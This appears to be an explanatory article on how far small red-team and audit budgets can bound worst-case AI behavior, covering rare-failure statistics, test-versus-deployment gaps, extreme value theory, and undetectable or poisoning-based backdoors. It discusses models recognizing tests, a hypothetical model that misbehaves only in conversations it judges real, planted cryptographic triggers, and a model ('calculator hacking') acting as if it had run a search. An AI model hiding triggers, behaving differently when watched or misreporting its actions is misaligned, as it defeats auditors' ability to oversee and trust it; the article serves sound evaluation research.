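# How much a small query budget can reveal about worst-case AI behavior

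## What does it mean to measure an AI system's worst behavior?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. When the system is an AI model, the red team sends it inputs that might draw out dangerous instructions or other unwanted behavior, and records the outputs. Robustness auditors do much the same with classifiers, the models that sort images or other data into categories. Both kinds of tester have a query budget, the number of queries they can make, where each query is one call to the model and returns one output. The deployed system will answer far more queries than that. The statistical problem is to determine how much the testers' queries can establish about the worst output in deployment.

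*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a test set for language models at hundreds to thousands of prompts, the texts a model replies to. *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of the September developer conference held by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a total of 1.2 billion users. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that this figure is weekly. In July 2025, with fewer users, OpenAI was already receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day (OpenAI, 2025). If one in a million replies to those messages were harmful, there would be about 2,500 harmful replies a day. A tester who sent 1,000 messages of the same kind would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any harmful reply.

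*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller example. With a million queries a day and a failure probability of one in a million, a model produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, and the other days have none. (The 63% is 1 − 1/e, which is roughly the chance of seeing a rare one-in-n event at least once in n tries.) The expected number of failures is therefore different from the chance of any failure, and neither describes the worst prompt.

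### Three targets

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on Monday and a harmful answer on Tuesday. Jones and colleagues therefore give each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a single output to that prompt shows the behavior in question. Write $p_i$ for the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. A tester who wants to know "how bad it gets" may then be after any of these:

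- The average failure rate, which is the mean of the $p_i$, weighted by how often users send each prompt.
- The chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses. If $n$ prompts each receive one output, this is $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$. Jones and colleagues call it the aggregate risk.
- The maximum, $\max_i p_i$, which is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt. It goes by the name of worst-prompt risk below. (Jones and colleagues write "worst-query risk", because they use "query" for the prompt itself.)

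Two systems can have the same average failure rate but very different worst-prompt risks. Suppose the users of two hypothetical systems pick at random, with equal odds, from the same million prompts. In System A, every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In System B, one prompt always produces a harmful output and the other 999,999 never do. Both systems have an average failure rate of one in a million and about a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million random uses. But the worst-prompt risk is one in a million for System A and 1 for System B.

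The two systems are equally dangerous in ordinary use, where harm comes about by chance, but System B is more dangerous once somebody is looking for harmful outputs. Anyone who finds its bad prompt can reuse or publish it, and the old average then no longer applies because people are no longer choosing that prompt at random. System A has no such prompt, and an attacker would need about 700,000 tries for an even chance of one harmful output.

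Aggregate risk is worth measuring as well as the maximum. In their experiments on misuse, Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability, because many small chances add up over a large deployment. An auditor who checked only for a prompt that reliably elicits the harmful behavior would pass such a system, which would be a mistake if a single failure could do serious damage.

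The maximum also depends on which prompts are included, and audits do not always specify this. The largest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts from some source is usually higher than the largest among 1,000 from the same source, and the largest among all prompts that anyone could type is higher still. Statisticians handle the first two cases with quantiles. A quantile is the value that a stated share of a population exceeds, so only 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities above the 99th percentile. Jones and colleagues use the 99th percentile as a guide to the worst of 100 prompts, and the 99.99th percentile as a guide to the worst of 10,000. These are only guides, since by the arithmetic above, the worst of 100 random prompts exceeds the 99th percentile about 63% of the time. Quantiles of a source also do not cover prompts that the source would never produce.

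These calculations usually assume that samples are independent (the result of one draw does not change the odds of the next) and identically distributed (all draws come from the same source with the same odds). Either assumption can fail in an audit. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats repeated outputs to one prompt as independent trials, but warns that shared model state or temporary server conditions may link them, which would make the calculated margins of error too narrow. The second assumption fails when the test prompts differ in kind from those real users send. Jones and colleagues assume that they do not differ, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

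### Two settings

Much of the older work on worst cases concerns image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture that a classifier labeled correctly until someone changed its pixel values by an amount too small for a person to notice. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the distortion as the size of the change, measured for instance as the Euclidean distance between the two pictures or as the largest change to any one value. The worst case in this first setting is the minimum distortion, which is the smallest change that makes the classifier alter its answer. A smaller minimum distortion is worse because it means a smaller change can cause an error. Each picture has its own minimum distortion, and it may differ greatly from one picture to the next.

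An ordinary classifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture, so a failure can be rare only because few inputs cause it. A tester with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal values, can search for those inputs using the gradient, which lists how fast an output changes as each pixel value changes slightly. The gradient gives the direction in which a small step changes the output fastest, and many attacks follow it step by step toward a different label. A tester with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs.

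In the second setting, a language model's outputs are random, so a failure can be rare either because few prompts lead to it or because a prompt leads to it only once in thousands of outputs. Angell and colleagues directly measured the second kind of rarity. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any tricks to get around refusals. They first drew one output per request by greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely next word. Then they drew 10,000 random outputs per request and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful output.

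| Model | Harmful output in one greedy sample | At least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look the same in the left-hand column but differ by ten points in the right-hand one. The columns differ in both the number of outputs and how they were drawn, so the number alone does not account for the whole jump. The comparison still shows that a single refusal is weak evidence about a prompt. All five models are fairly small, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest systems in use.

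A failure can be rare because few prompts trigger it or because those prompts trigger it only some of the time, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between trying more prompts and repeating each one more often. With 1,000 queries, a tester can send 1,000 prompts once each or 10 prompts 100 times each. The first plan covers more prompts, but if one of them fails one time in fifty, a single query will usually miss the failure. The second plan will usually catch it, but only if that prompt is among the ten. Broadwater tested the same set of about 90 prompts with the usual few outputs per prompt and then with many more, and found that models with similar scores on the first test could have substantially different failure rates on the second.

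### Who decides what counts as a failure

Checking a classifier only requires seeing whether its label changed. With a language model, a person or another system has to read the output and decide whether it counts as bad behavior, and at 10,000 outputs per prompt, another model nearly always does this. The judge is the person, classifier or model that makes this decision, and judge error is the rate at which it gets the decision wrong, either by flagging an acceptable output or by missing a bad one.

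Measuring an AI system's worst behavior starts with defining failure. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scored each output on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Broadwater counted as a failure every output that a judge did not label safe and coherent, including gibberish and outputs the judge could not classify. A garbled, useless reply is a failure under the second definition but not necessarily under the first, so failure rates from the two papers are not comparable.

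The judge can also simply make mistakes, which matter more the rarer the failure is. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, which would be excellent for most purposes. After 10,000 harmless outputs to a single prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%, so a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on most prompts. Angell and colleagues' results provide a partial check on the false-alarm rate. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of the requests went through 10,000 outputs without a single flag, which would be very unlikely if the judge's false-alarm rate on that model's outputs were much above 2 in 100,000. The other models write differently, so the check only partly applies to them. A search for the maximum is more exposed to false alarms than an estimate of the average, because it keeps the highest of many scores and so tends to keep the judge's mistakes.

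### Why search is one-sided

Ignoring judge error for now, a tester who finds a failure has proved that the worst case is at least that bad, but one who finds none has proved very little. For example, an auditor who sends System B 1,000 random prompts will miss the bad one 99.9% of the time. The auditor will then see the same clean record that a system with no bad prompts would produce, even though System B's worst-prompt risk is 1.

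An upper bound on a quantity is a number it cannot exceed, and a lower bound is a number it cannot fall below. If an attack changes a classifier's label with a distortion of 2, then 2 is an upper bound on the minimum distortion needed to change the label, though the true minimum may be 1.9 or 0.1. A better attack can lower this bound, but a failed attack leaves it unchanged. A safety guarantee requires a lower bound, which is a distance within which no change to the input alters the label. Weng and colleagues observe that any successful attack provides an upper bound, while a lower bound is "not easy to find". Methods that formally check every input in a region could provide one, but in 2018 Weng and colleagues judged these methods practical only for very small networks.

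(For language models the words swap places, because a high elicitation probability is the bad direction. A prompt that fails often gives a lower bound on the worst-prompt risk, and a guarantee would need an upper bound.)

Weng and colleagues also warn that, as a result, a network's reported robustness to an attack depends on the attack as much as on the network. If a developer trains a network on the adversarial examples that one attack produces, that attack will mostly fail afterward and the score will improve. But the minimum distortion may hardly change, and the network may still be vulnerable to attacks the developer never tried.

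A failure that a tester finds is also not equally informative about all three targets. Jones and colleagues point out that a search that optimizes for bad behavior can find cases too rare to arise in practice, and can also miss real ones by searching in the wrong place or stopping short of the true worst. A tester who finds a bizarre prompt that breaks the model every time has learned a lot about the maximum over all possible prompts, but almost nothing about the average failure rate unless people start sending that prompt.

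Attacks bound a system's worst behavior from one side only, so researchers have tried to estimate the other side from samples. Weng and colleagues did this for classifiers with a score called CLEVER, which uses gradients sampled around an image. Jones and colleagues used a small set of prompts to forecast the worst result in a larger set. Such estimates can be too high or too low, so they are not bounds, and the dangerous error is the one that makes a system look safer than it is.

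## What do the results of a small test prove without further assumptions?

Suppose an AI system fails on a share ε of the queries from some source, and an auditor sends it m queries from that source. Each query passes with probability 1 − ε, so all m pass with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. This holds for any system and any pattern of failures, as long as the queries are sampled independently from the source the auditor wants to draw conclusions about.

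### When nothing fails

If an auditor sees no failures in $m$ queries, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the highest rate $\varepsilon$ at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance. Solving $(1-\varepsilon)^m = 0.05$ gives $\varepsilon = 1-0.05^{1/m}$, which is close to $3/m$ because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far. An AI auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 queries can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

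The same formula gives the budget for finding a failure. If the failure rate is ε, the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to see at least one failure with probability 1 − η. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that this takes 2,996 queries for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The higher confidence takes only about 1.5 times as many queries, but a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many. Excluding a rate of one in a million at the 95% level takes about 3 million queries with no failures.

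*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often an unsafe system would produce a clean record by luck. The first column uses 520 prompts, the size of the well-known public test set AdvBench, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | Clean record, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
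|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues that such tests are far from worthless, and the top row supports this. A run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds that a system's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. It multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

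The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of audits with 1,000 queries would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. That claim would need a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the rate before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* compares the rule of three with this Bayesian approach and favors priors that contain real information, partly because the supposedly neutral ones give different limits. After 1,000 clean queries, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives a 95% limit of 0.30%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 0.19%. An auditor who knows how similar systems have behaved could choose a better prior than either, but the conclusion would then depend on that knowledge as well as on the test.

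### When something fails, and what to count

A record with failures in it also pins down the rate from below. Suppose 10 of 10,000 queries fail. The best estimate is 0.001, and the exact binomial interval (also called the Clopper-Pearson interval) runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. At the lower end, ten or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and at the upper end, ten or fewer would. So ten failures locate the rate within a factor of about four. (Some auditors keep the 2.5% convention when there are no failures. The upper limit is then 3.7/m instead of 3/m, so a report should state which one it uses.)

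These intervals count every query as independent evidence, which often overstates the evidence. Test authors tend to write prompts in families of variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts without a failure then count for about 294, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, but correlation within families clearly raises the limit.

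The result also depends on whether the auditor counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites the AI developer Anthropic, which disclosed that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were worse than the refusal. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

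All these limits apply to an average. System B, the earlier example with a single prompt that always fails, is well within the 0.3% limit. To limit the elicitation probability of one prompt, an auditor has to repeat that prompt. Repeating it 10,000 times with only clean outputs gives a limit of about 0.03% for that prompt and no limit for any other.

### Many attempts at one task

A low failure rate per attempt may give little assurance of safety when a system can keep trying. This problem arises with agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps. To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, evaluators sometimes divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and record whether it gets past that milestone.

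*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an all-zero record of this kind implies about a long series of attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when it fails. Let p be the chance of passing any one milestone, k the number of milestones and B the number of attempts. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly $Bp^k$ when p is small. If it keeps its progress, it needs k successes in total, and the chance is roughly $(Bp)^k/k!$. For four milestones, a hundred attempts and p = 0.001, the chance is about one in 10 billion with resets and about four in a million without.

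The number of attempts an audit can certify depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found that the same forty failures show, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure resets the agent, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

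Even these figures hold only if the agent's chance of success from a prepared starting point is at least as high as its chance at the same milestone in real use, whatever has happened before. The audit cannot check this condition, and an agent that learns from its mistakes or gets a hint from a user could violate it.

### The largest value in a sample

Many audits give each prompt or output a score, such as an elicitation probability or a rating of how harmful an answer is, and report the highest. If the test and deployment scores are independent and come from the same source, then each of the m test scores and the next deployment score has the same chance of being the highest. The deployment score therefore beats all the test scores with probability 1/(m + 1), or less if ties are possible. After 1,000 tests, a million uses would produce up to about 1,000 scores above the test maximum on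 average.

That figure is an average over many possible audits, and an unlucky audit leaves more. Control engineers worked out how much more in the 1990s. They wanted to know whether a controller would keep a machine stable when the machine's physical properties differed from the design, and computing the exact worst case was often infeasible. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, instead proposed to sample possible values at random and derived how many samples are enough. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, give the result in this form: with probability at least 1 − η, no more than a share ε of the source lies above the sample maximum, provided that

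$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))}.$$

The reasoning is the same as for clean records. The maximum can fall short of the top share ε only if all m samples miss that share, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. (Integrating this probability over ε from 0 to 1 gives 1/(m + 1), the average from the pool argument.) With 1,000 tests and η = 0.05, ε is about 0.3%. So in up to one audit in twenty, more than 0.3% of the source will lie above the maximum found, which is about 3,000 exceedances in a million uses. Chen and Zhou also show that when the scores vary continuously, no smaller sample gives the same guarantee.

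The number of uncertain quantities does not appear in the formula, so a system with a thousand of them needs no more samples than a system with two. The guarantee limits how often later scores exceed the record, but not by how much.

Two systems can produce identical records in 1,000 tests even if one can cause far more damage than the other. For example, the most damaging output in both records might cause $900 of damage, and one use in 1,000 of either system might cause more. Those uses might cause at most $1,000 of damage in one system and up to $1 billion in the other. Extreme value theory, which extrapolates beyond the largest value seen, can estimate how far damage could exceed $900, but only by assuming something about the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that holds the rarest and most extreme values.

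### When the tests differ from real use

The conclusions so far hold only if the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Kaur points out that without some link between the two, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. The failures may all lie in a kind of input that is very common in deployment but almost never appears in the tests.

Srivastava measures how large the resulting error must be. Call an input that sets off bad behavior a trigger, and suppose that triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of real ones. Losses run from 0 to 1. The average loss is $\ell_0$ on ordinary inputs and $\ell_1$ on triggers, and $L = |\ell_1-\ell_0|$ is the gap between them. The auditor is passive, which means that the m queries are random draws from the test source, and has to estimate the average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that for any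 method of estimation there is a system on which the expected error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof compares two models. The safe one has no trigger, and the unsafe one behaves identically except on trigger inputs, so their losses in deployment differ by δL. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ the test contains no trigger, and the auditor sees the same record from either model. The auditor must then give one estimate for both, and any estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. If the models are equally likely, the estimate is off by at least that much at least half of the time when the test contains no trigger. Multiplying this one-half by δL/2 and by $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ gives the bound.

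For example, let ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and m = 1,000, with no loss on ordinary inputs. The safe model never fails in deployment and the unsafe one fails in 10% of uses, yet the unsafe one has about a 90% chance of a clean test. The bound guarantees an error of at least 0.023, but the actual error is somewhat larger. After a clean test, the auditor's best estimate of the loss is about 0.0475, which is off by about five percentage points for either model.

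More queries help only if the trigger sometimes appears in the tests. At 30,000 queries, the bound in this example falls to about 0.001. But if ε is zero, the bound stays at δL/4 no matter how large the budget is.

Such gaps between tests and deployment can arise without an attacker. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that saw little snow in testing and then goes to a driver in a snowy region. For language models, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test set, with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of overlap in wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the test sets resemble the actual attacks they were meant to imitate.

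A model may also be able to recognize a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38% of the real ones. If a model with this accuracy misbehaved in exactly the conversations it took to be real, then in the terms above, ε would be at most 0.011 and δ about 0.95. The study did not find a model that behaves this way, but it found that nearly every test contains the information a model would need to do so.

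### Auditors who choose their queries

A red team chooses each query in light of earlier answers instead of drawing prompts at random, and it can use prompts from outside the test source. Srivastava's bound for this adaptive case is $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$. With the numbers from the example, it comes to 0.0000225, a thousandth of the passive bound.

The bound is small because the proof spreads trigger inputs so evenly that every query has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the auditor chooses it. Real users then hit triggers just as rarely, so the unsafe model's average loss in deployment is only 0.0001, and an auditor who reported zero would be off by that much. A rate of 0.0001 could still matter at scale, since it would mean 250,000 failures in 2.5 billion messages. But the result does not show that a system can look safe to a red team and then fail in 10% of real uses.

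Srivastava uses cryptography to get a gap of that size against an adaptive auditor. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. In the construction, each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random test inputs practically never meet this condition. Whoever controls the deployment holds the key and can make every input meet it, so δ = 1.

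This proof assumes that such functions exist, which no one has proved. It also requires that the auditor be unable to compute the function even in the easy direction, which anyone can do in ordinary public-key cryptography. This second condition seems more fragile. As Srivastava acknowledges, an auditor who could compute the easy direction could pick any second part, compute the matching first part and set off the trigger at once.

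Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor from a customer. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves loans, and the contractor plants a backdoor that can change the decision on any application when a few details are altered. One construction uses digital signatures and works on any model. A customer who can only send queries cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Another construction is undetectable even to a customer who has the weights and the training data, because the contractor follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems. This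 matters for robustness audits because a classifier with no adversarial examples can be indistinguishable, by any efficient test, from one in which every input has an adversarial example. They suggest some defenses that do not require finding the backdoor, such as adding random noise to each input, but the noise has to be large enough to mask the contractor's changes, and the contractor may have planned for it.

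Many backdoor attacks work by poisoning, which means slipping examples with chosen labels into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the trigger enters the training only through those labels, a defender with access to the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it. The training that installs such a trigger is itself a way to learn it from labeled examples, so the defender can rerun that training. In experiments on four language models, the defender could recover a trigger simple enough for the model to learn, and attempts to install a trigger with cryptographic strength failed. The result does not cover the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, which insert backdoors in other ways.

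### What this implies for models nobody has rigged

Srivastava says explicitly that the bounds concern worst-case constructions and do not show that ordinary models contain such triggers. Cryptographic triggers in particular seem unlikely to arise by accident. Kaneko's result is some evidence for this, because ordinary training also learns from examples and so could not produce a trigger that is infeasible to learn from labeled examples. But a trigger that a defender could learn from examples may still be hard to find without them, and an auditor whose tests have found no failures has no examples to learn from.

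The passive bound is harder to dismiss because the inputs it relies on need only be rare in the tests and common in use, like the snow. It also assumes that the unsafe model behaves normally on all other inputs, which is probably not quite true of real models. A car that fails in snow may already brake late in heavy rain, and a tester could notice that. But how often failures give such warnings depends on the system, so an auditor who relies on them has added an assumption. The bounds show that a clean record alone cannot establish whether a system is safe, but they don't give the probability that a system with a clean record is unsafe.

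Srivastava gives a theorem in favor of white-box access, but it assumes that some of the auditor's samples come from deployment. Suppose the auditor has a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal values and detects with some accuracy when a trigger is active. Let γ be the probe's quality, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The auditor can then estimate the loss in deployment to within a margin $\varepsilon_R$, with probability 1 − η, from $(18/\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2)\ln(12/\eta)$ samples. With γ = 0.8, a margin of 0.01 and η = 0.05, that is about 1.5 million samples. An auditor who has real inputs could instead run the model on them and average the losses. By the standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), this needs only about 18,000 inputs for the same margin and probability. The real inputs are therefore the useful part of this theorem's setup. Access to weights can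 help in other ways, for instance in estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample.

Williams and colleagues tried to supply realistic inputs before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it. These conversations were recognized as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use. The method predicted most rates of misbehavior reasonably well but missed some by a wide margin. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model, so realistic prompts alone are not enough.

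Monitoring after release removes the gap, because the samples are then real conversations. The trigger in the earlier example, which needed about 30,000 test queries for a 95% chance of detection, would need only about 30 real conversations. The drawback is that the failures have by then reached users. A monitor also has to recognize failures that nobody has described before. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they checked about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 after its release for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new kinds. They found none, which under those assumptions rules out any new kind with a rate of about 0.003% or more. The rule of three would have given a limit roughly seven times lower, but it is valid only if the audit would catch even a single case.

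Testing before release is unlikely to catch rarer failures, even with realistic prompts. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

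## How does extreme value theory extrapolate beyond the largest value seen?

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate how far the damage in deployment could exceed the $900 seen in the earlier example. Engineers have long used it for floods and storms, such as when they must decide how high to build a dam with only a few decades of measurements. An auditor can use it if every output has a severity, a numerical score for how bad the output is. The auditor fits a curve to the highest severities in the test and extends it beyond the largest one. This approach is justified by a theorem that leaves only a few possible shapes for the curve.

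### The three limit laws

The largest of m values drawn independently from one fixed distribution, $M_m$, tends to increase with m. To put maxima from batches of different sizes on a common scale, one subtracts a number $b_m$ and divides by a number $a_m$, both of which depend on m. According to the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of $(M_m-b_m)/a_m$ converges as m grows, and the limit is not a single point, then the limit must be one of three kinds of distribution, up to a shift or a change of scale. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) compares this to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many values tend to follow a bell curve almost regardless of how the values are distributed.

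A simple example of each law follows from the fact that $(1-c/m)^m$ approaches $e^{-c}$ as m grows.

- The Gumbel law is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Suppose customers enter a shop at random moments, so that the chance of a gap longer than x times the average is $e^{-x}$. The longest of m gaps is then below $\ln m + x$ with probability $(1-e^{-x}/m)^m$, which approaches the Gumbel law. The longest of 1,000 gaps is typically about 7 times the average, and the longest of a million about 14 times.
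- The Fréchet law is $\exp(-x^{-\alpha})$ for positive x, where α is a positive number. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the share of people with more than x is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Dividing the largest of m fortunes by a multiple of $m^{1/\alpha}$ gives the Fréchet law. With α = 1.5, a group a thousand times larger has a largest fortune about 100 times larger.
- The reverse Weibull law is $\exp(-(-x)^{\alpha})$ for negative x, and 1 from zero upward. If a bus comes every ten minutes and passengers arrive at random, their waits are spread evenly between zero and ten minutes. The longest wait gets closer to ten minutes as the number of passengers grows, but never passes it.

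Gruffaz and colleagues use evenly spread values like these waits to show why a sample maximum is too optimistic. On average, the largest of n values is only n/(n + 1) of the true limit.

Statisticians usually combine the three laws into one formula, the generalized extreme value distribution:

$$P(M_m \le x) \approx \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale, and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet law, which has a heavy tail with no upper limit. A negative ξ gives the reverse Weibull law, which has a finite upper limit at $\mu+\sigma/|\xi|$. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel law. The CLEVER score for image classifiers relies on the reverse Weibull law, while Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel-type tail in their forecasts for language models.

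An audit may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the draws are independent, although the same laws hold for many series in which nearby values are related (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *How Long Should a Block Be?*). A batch of m related values then behaves like a batch of θm independent ones, where θ is at most 1. The distribution must also stay fixed, and it doesn't if the developer updates the model halfway through the test or a red team adapts its queries to earlier answers.

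Some scoring scales rule out a limit law. On the five-step scale that Angell and colleagues used, the maximum of a large enough batch is almost always the top score of 1, so there is nothing to extrapolate.

Finally, the theorem describes what happens as batches grow without limit, but an auditor's batches are finite. How large they need to be depends on the distribution, which the auditor does not know.

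### Two ways to fit the curve

The older method splits the data into equal batches, keeps the largest value of each, and fits the combined formula to these maxima. An auditor with 1,000 severities could make 50 batches of 20. Larger batches would bring the distribution of the maxima closer to the limit law but leave fewer maxima to fit.

Belzile and Davison show how short batches can distort a forecast, using 921 daily wind gusts from a weather station in Southern California, the strongest of which was 92 miles per hour. With one-day batches, they estimated from the fitted curve that the strongest gust in 50 years would be far above 92. Batches of more than two days gave lower forecasts that roughly agreed.

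The batch method throws away the second-largest value in a batch even when it is larger than the maximum of another batch. The alternative is to choose a high threshold u and keep every value above it. A second theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, covers the same distributions as the first. As u rises, the amount X by which an exceedance passes the threshold comes to follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

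$$P(X > x) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad \text{or } e^{-x/\sigma} \text{ if } \xi=0.$$

The shape parameter ξ has the same value as in the batch formula, but σ now depends on the threshold. If ξ is negative, no value can lie more than $\sigma/|\xi|$ above the threshold.

If this distribution holds exactly above one threshold u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and with σ replaced by σ + ξ(v − u) (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*). This property makes the distribution suitable for extrapolation, because a curve fitted to the top 5% of severities would then also describe the top 0.0001%.

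### From 1,000 prompts to one in a million

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts, scores the severity of one output for each, and sets the threshold at the top 5%. That leaves 50 exceedances. The auditor wants to know the severity that only one output in a million will exceed.

One output in 20 passes the threshold, so the target is the level that one exceedance in 50,000 passes (because 0.000001/0.05 = 1/50,000). Setting the generalized Pareto formula equal to 1/50,000 and solving for x gives

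$$x = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(50{,}000^{\,\xi}-1\right), \qquad \text{or } \sigma\ln 50{,}000 \text{ if } \xi=0.$$

If ξ is zero, the one-in-a-million severity therefore lies 10.8σ above the threshold.

The auditor estimates ξ from the 50 exceedances, usually by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of ξ and σ that make the data most probable. When the number of exceedances n is large and ξ is above −1/2, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its error) is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$. With ξ = 0 and n = 50, the standard error is about 0.14. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an auditor who estimates ξ at zero can't rule out values as low as −0.28 or as high as 0.28.

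With σ held fixed, the two ends of this interval give very different answers. For ξ = −0.28, the power $50{,}000^{-0.28}$ is 0.048, so x = (1 − 0.048)σ/0.28, or about 3.4σ. For ξ = +0.28, the power is 20.7, so x = 19.7σ/0.28, or about 70σ. The same formula gives the severity at less extreme levels:

| Share of outputs above this severity | ξ = −0.28 | ξ = 0 | ξ = +0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4σ | 3.9σ | 7.1σ |
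| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9σ | 6.2σ | 16.8σ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.2σ | 8.5σ | 35σ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.4σ | 10.8σ | 70σ |

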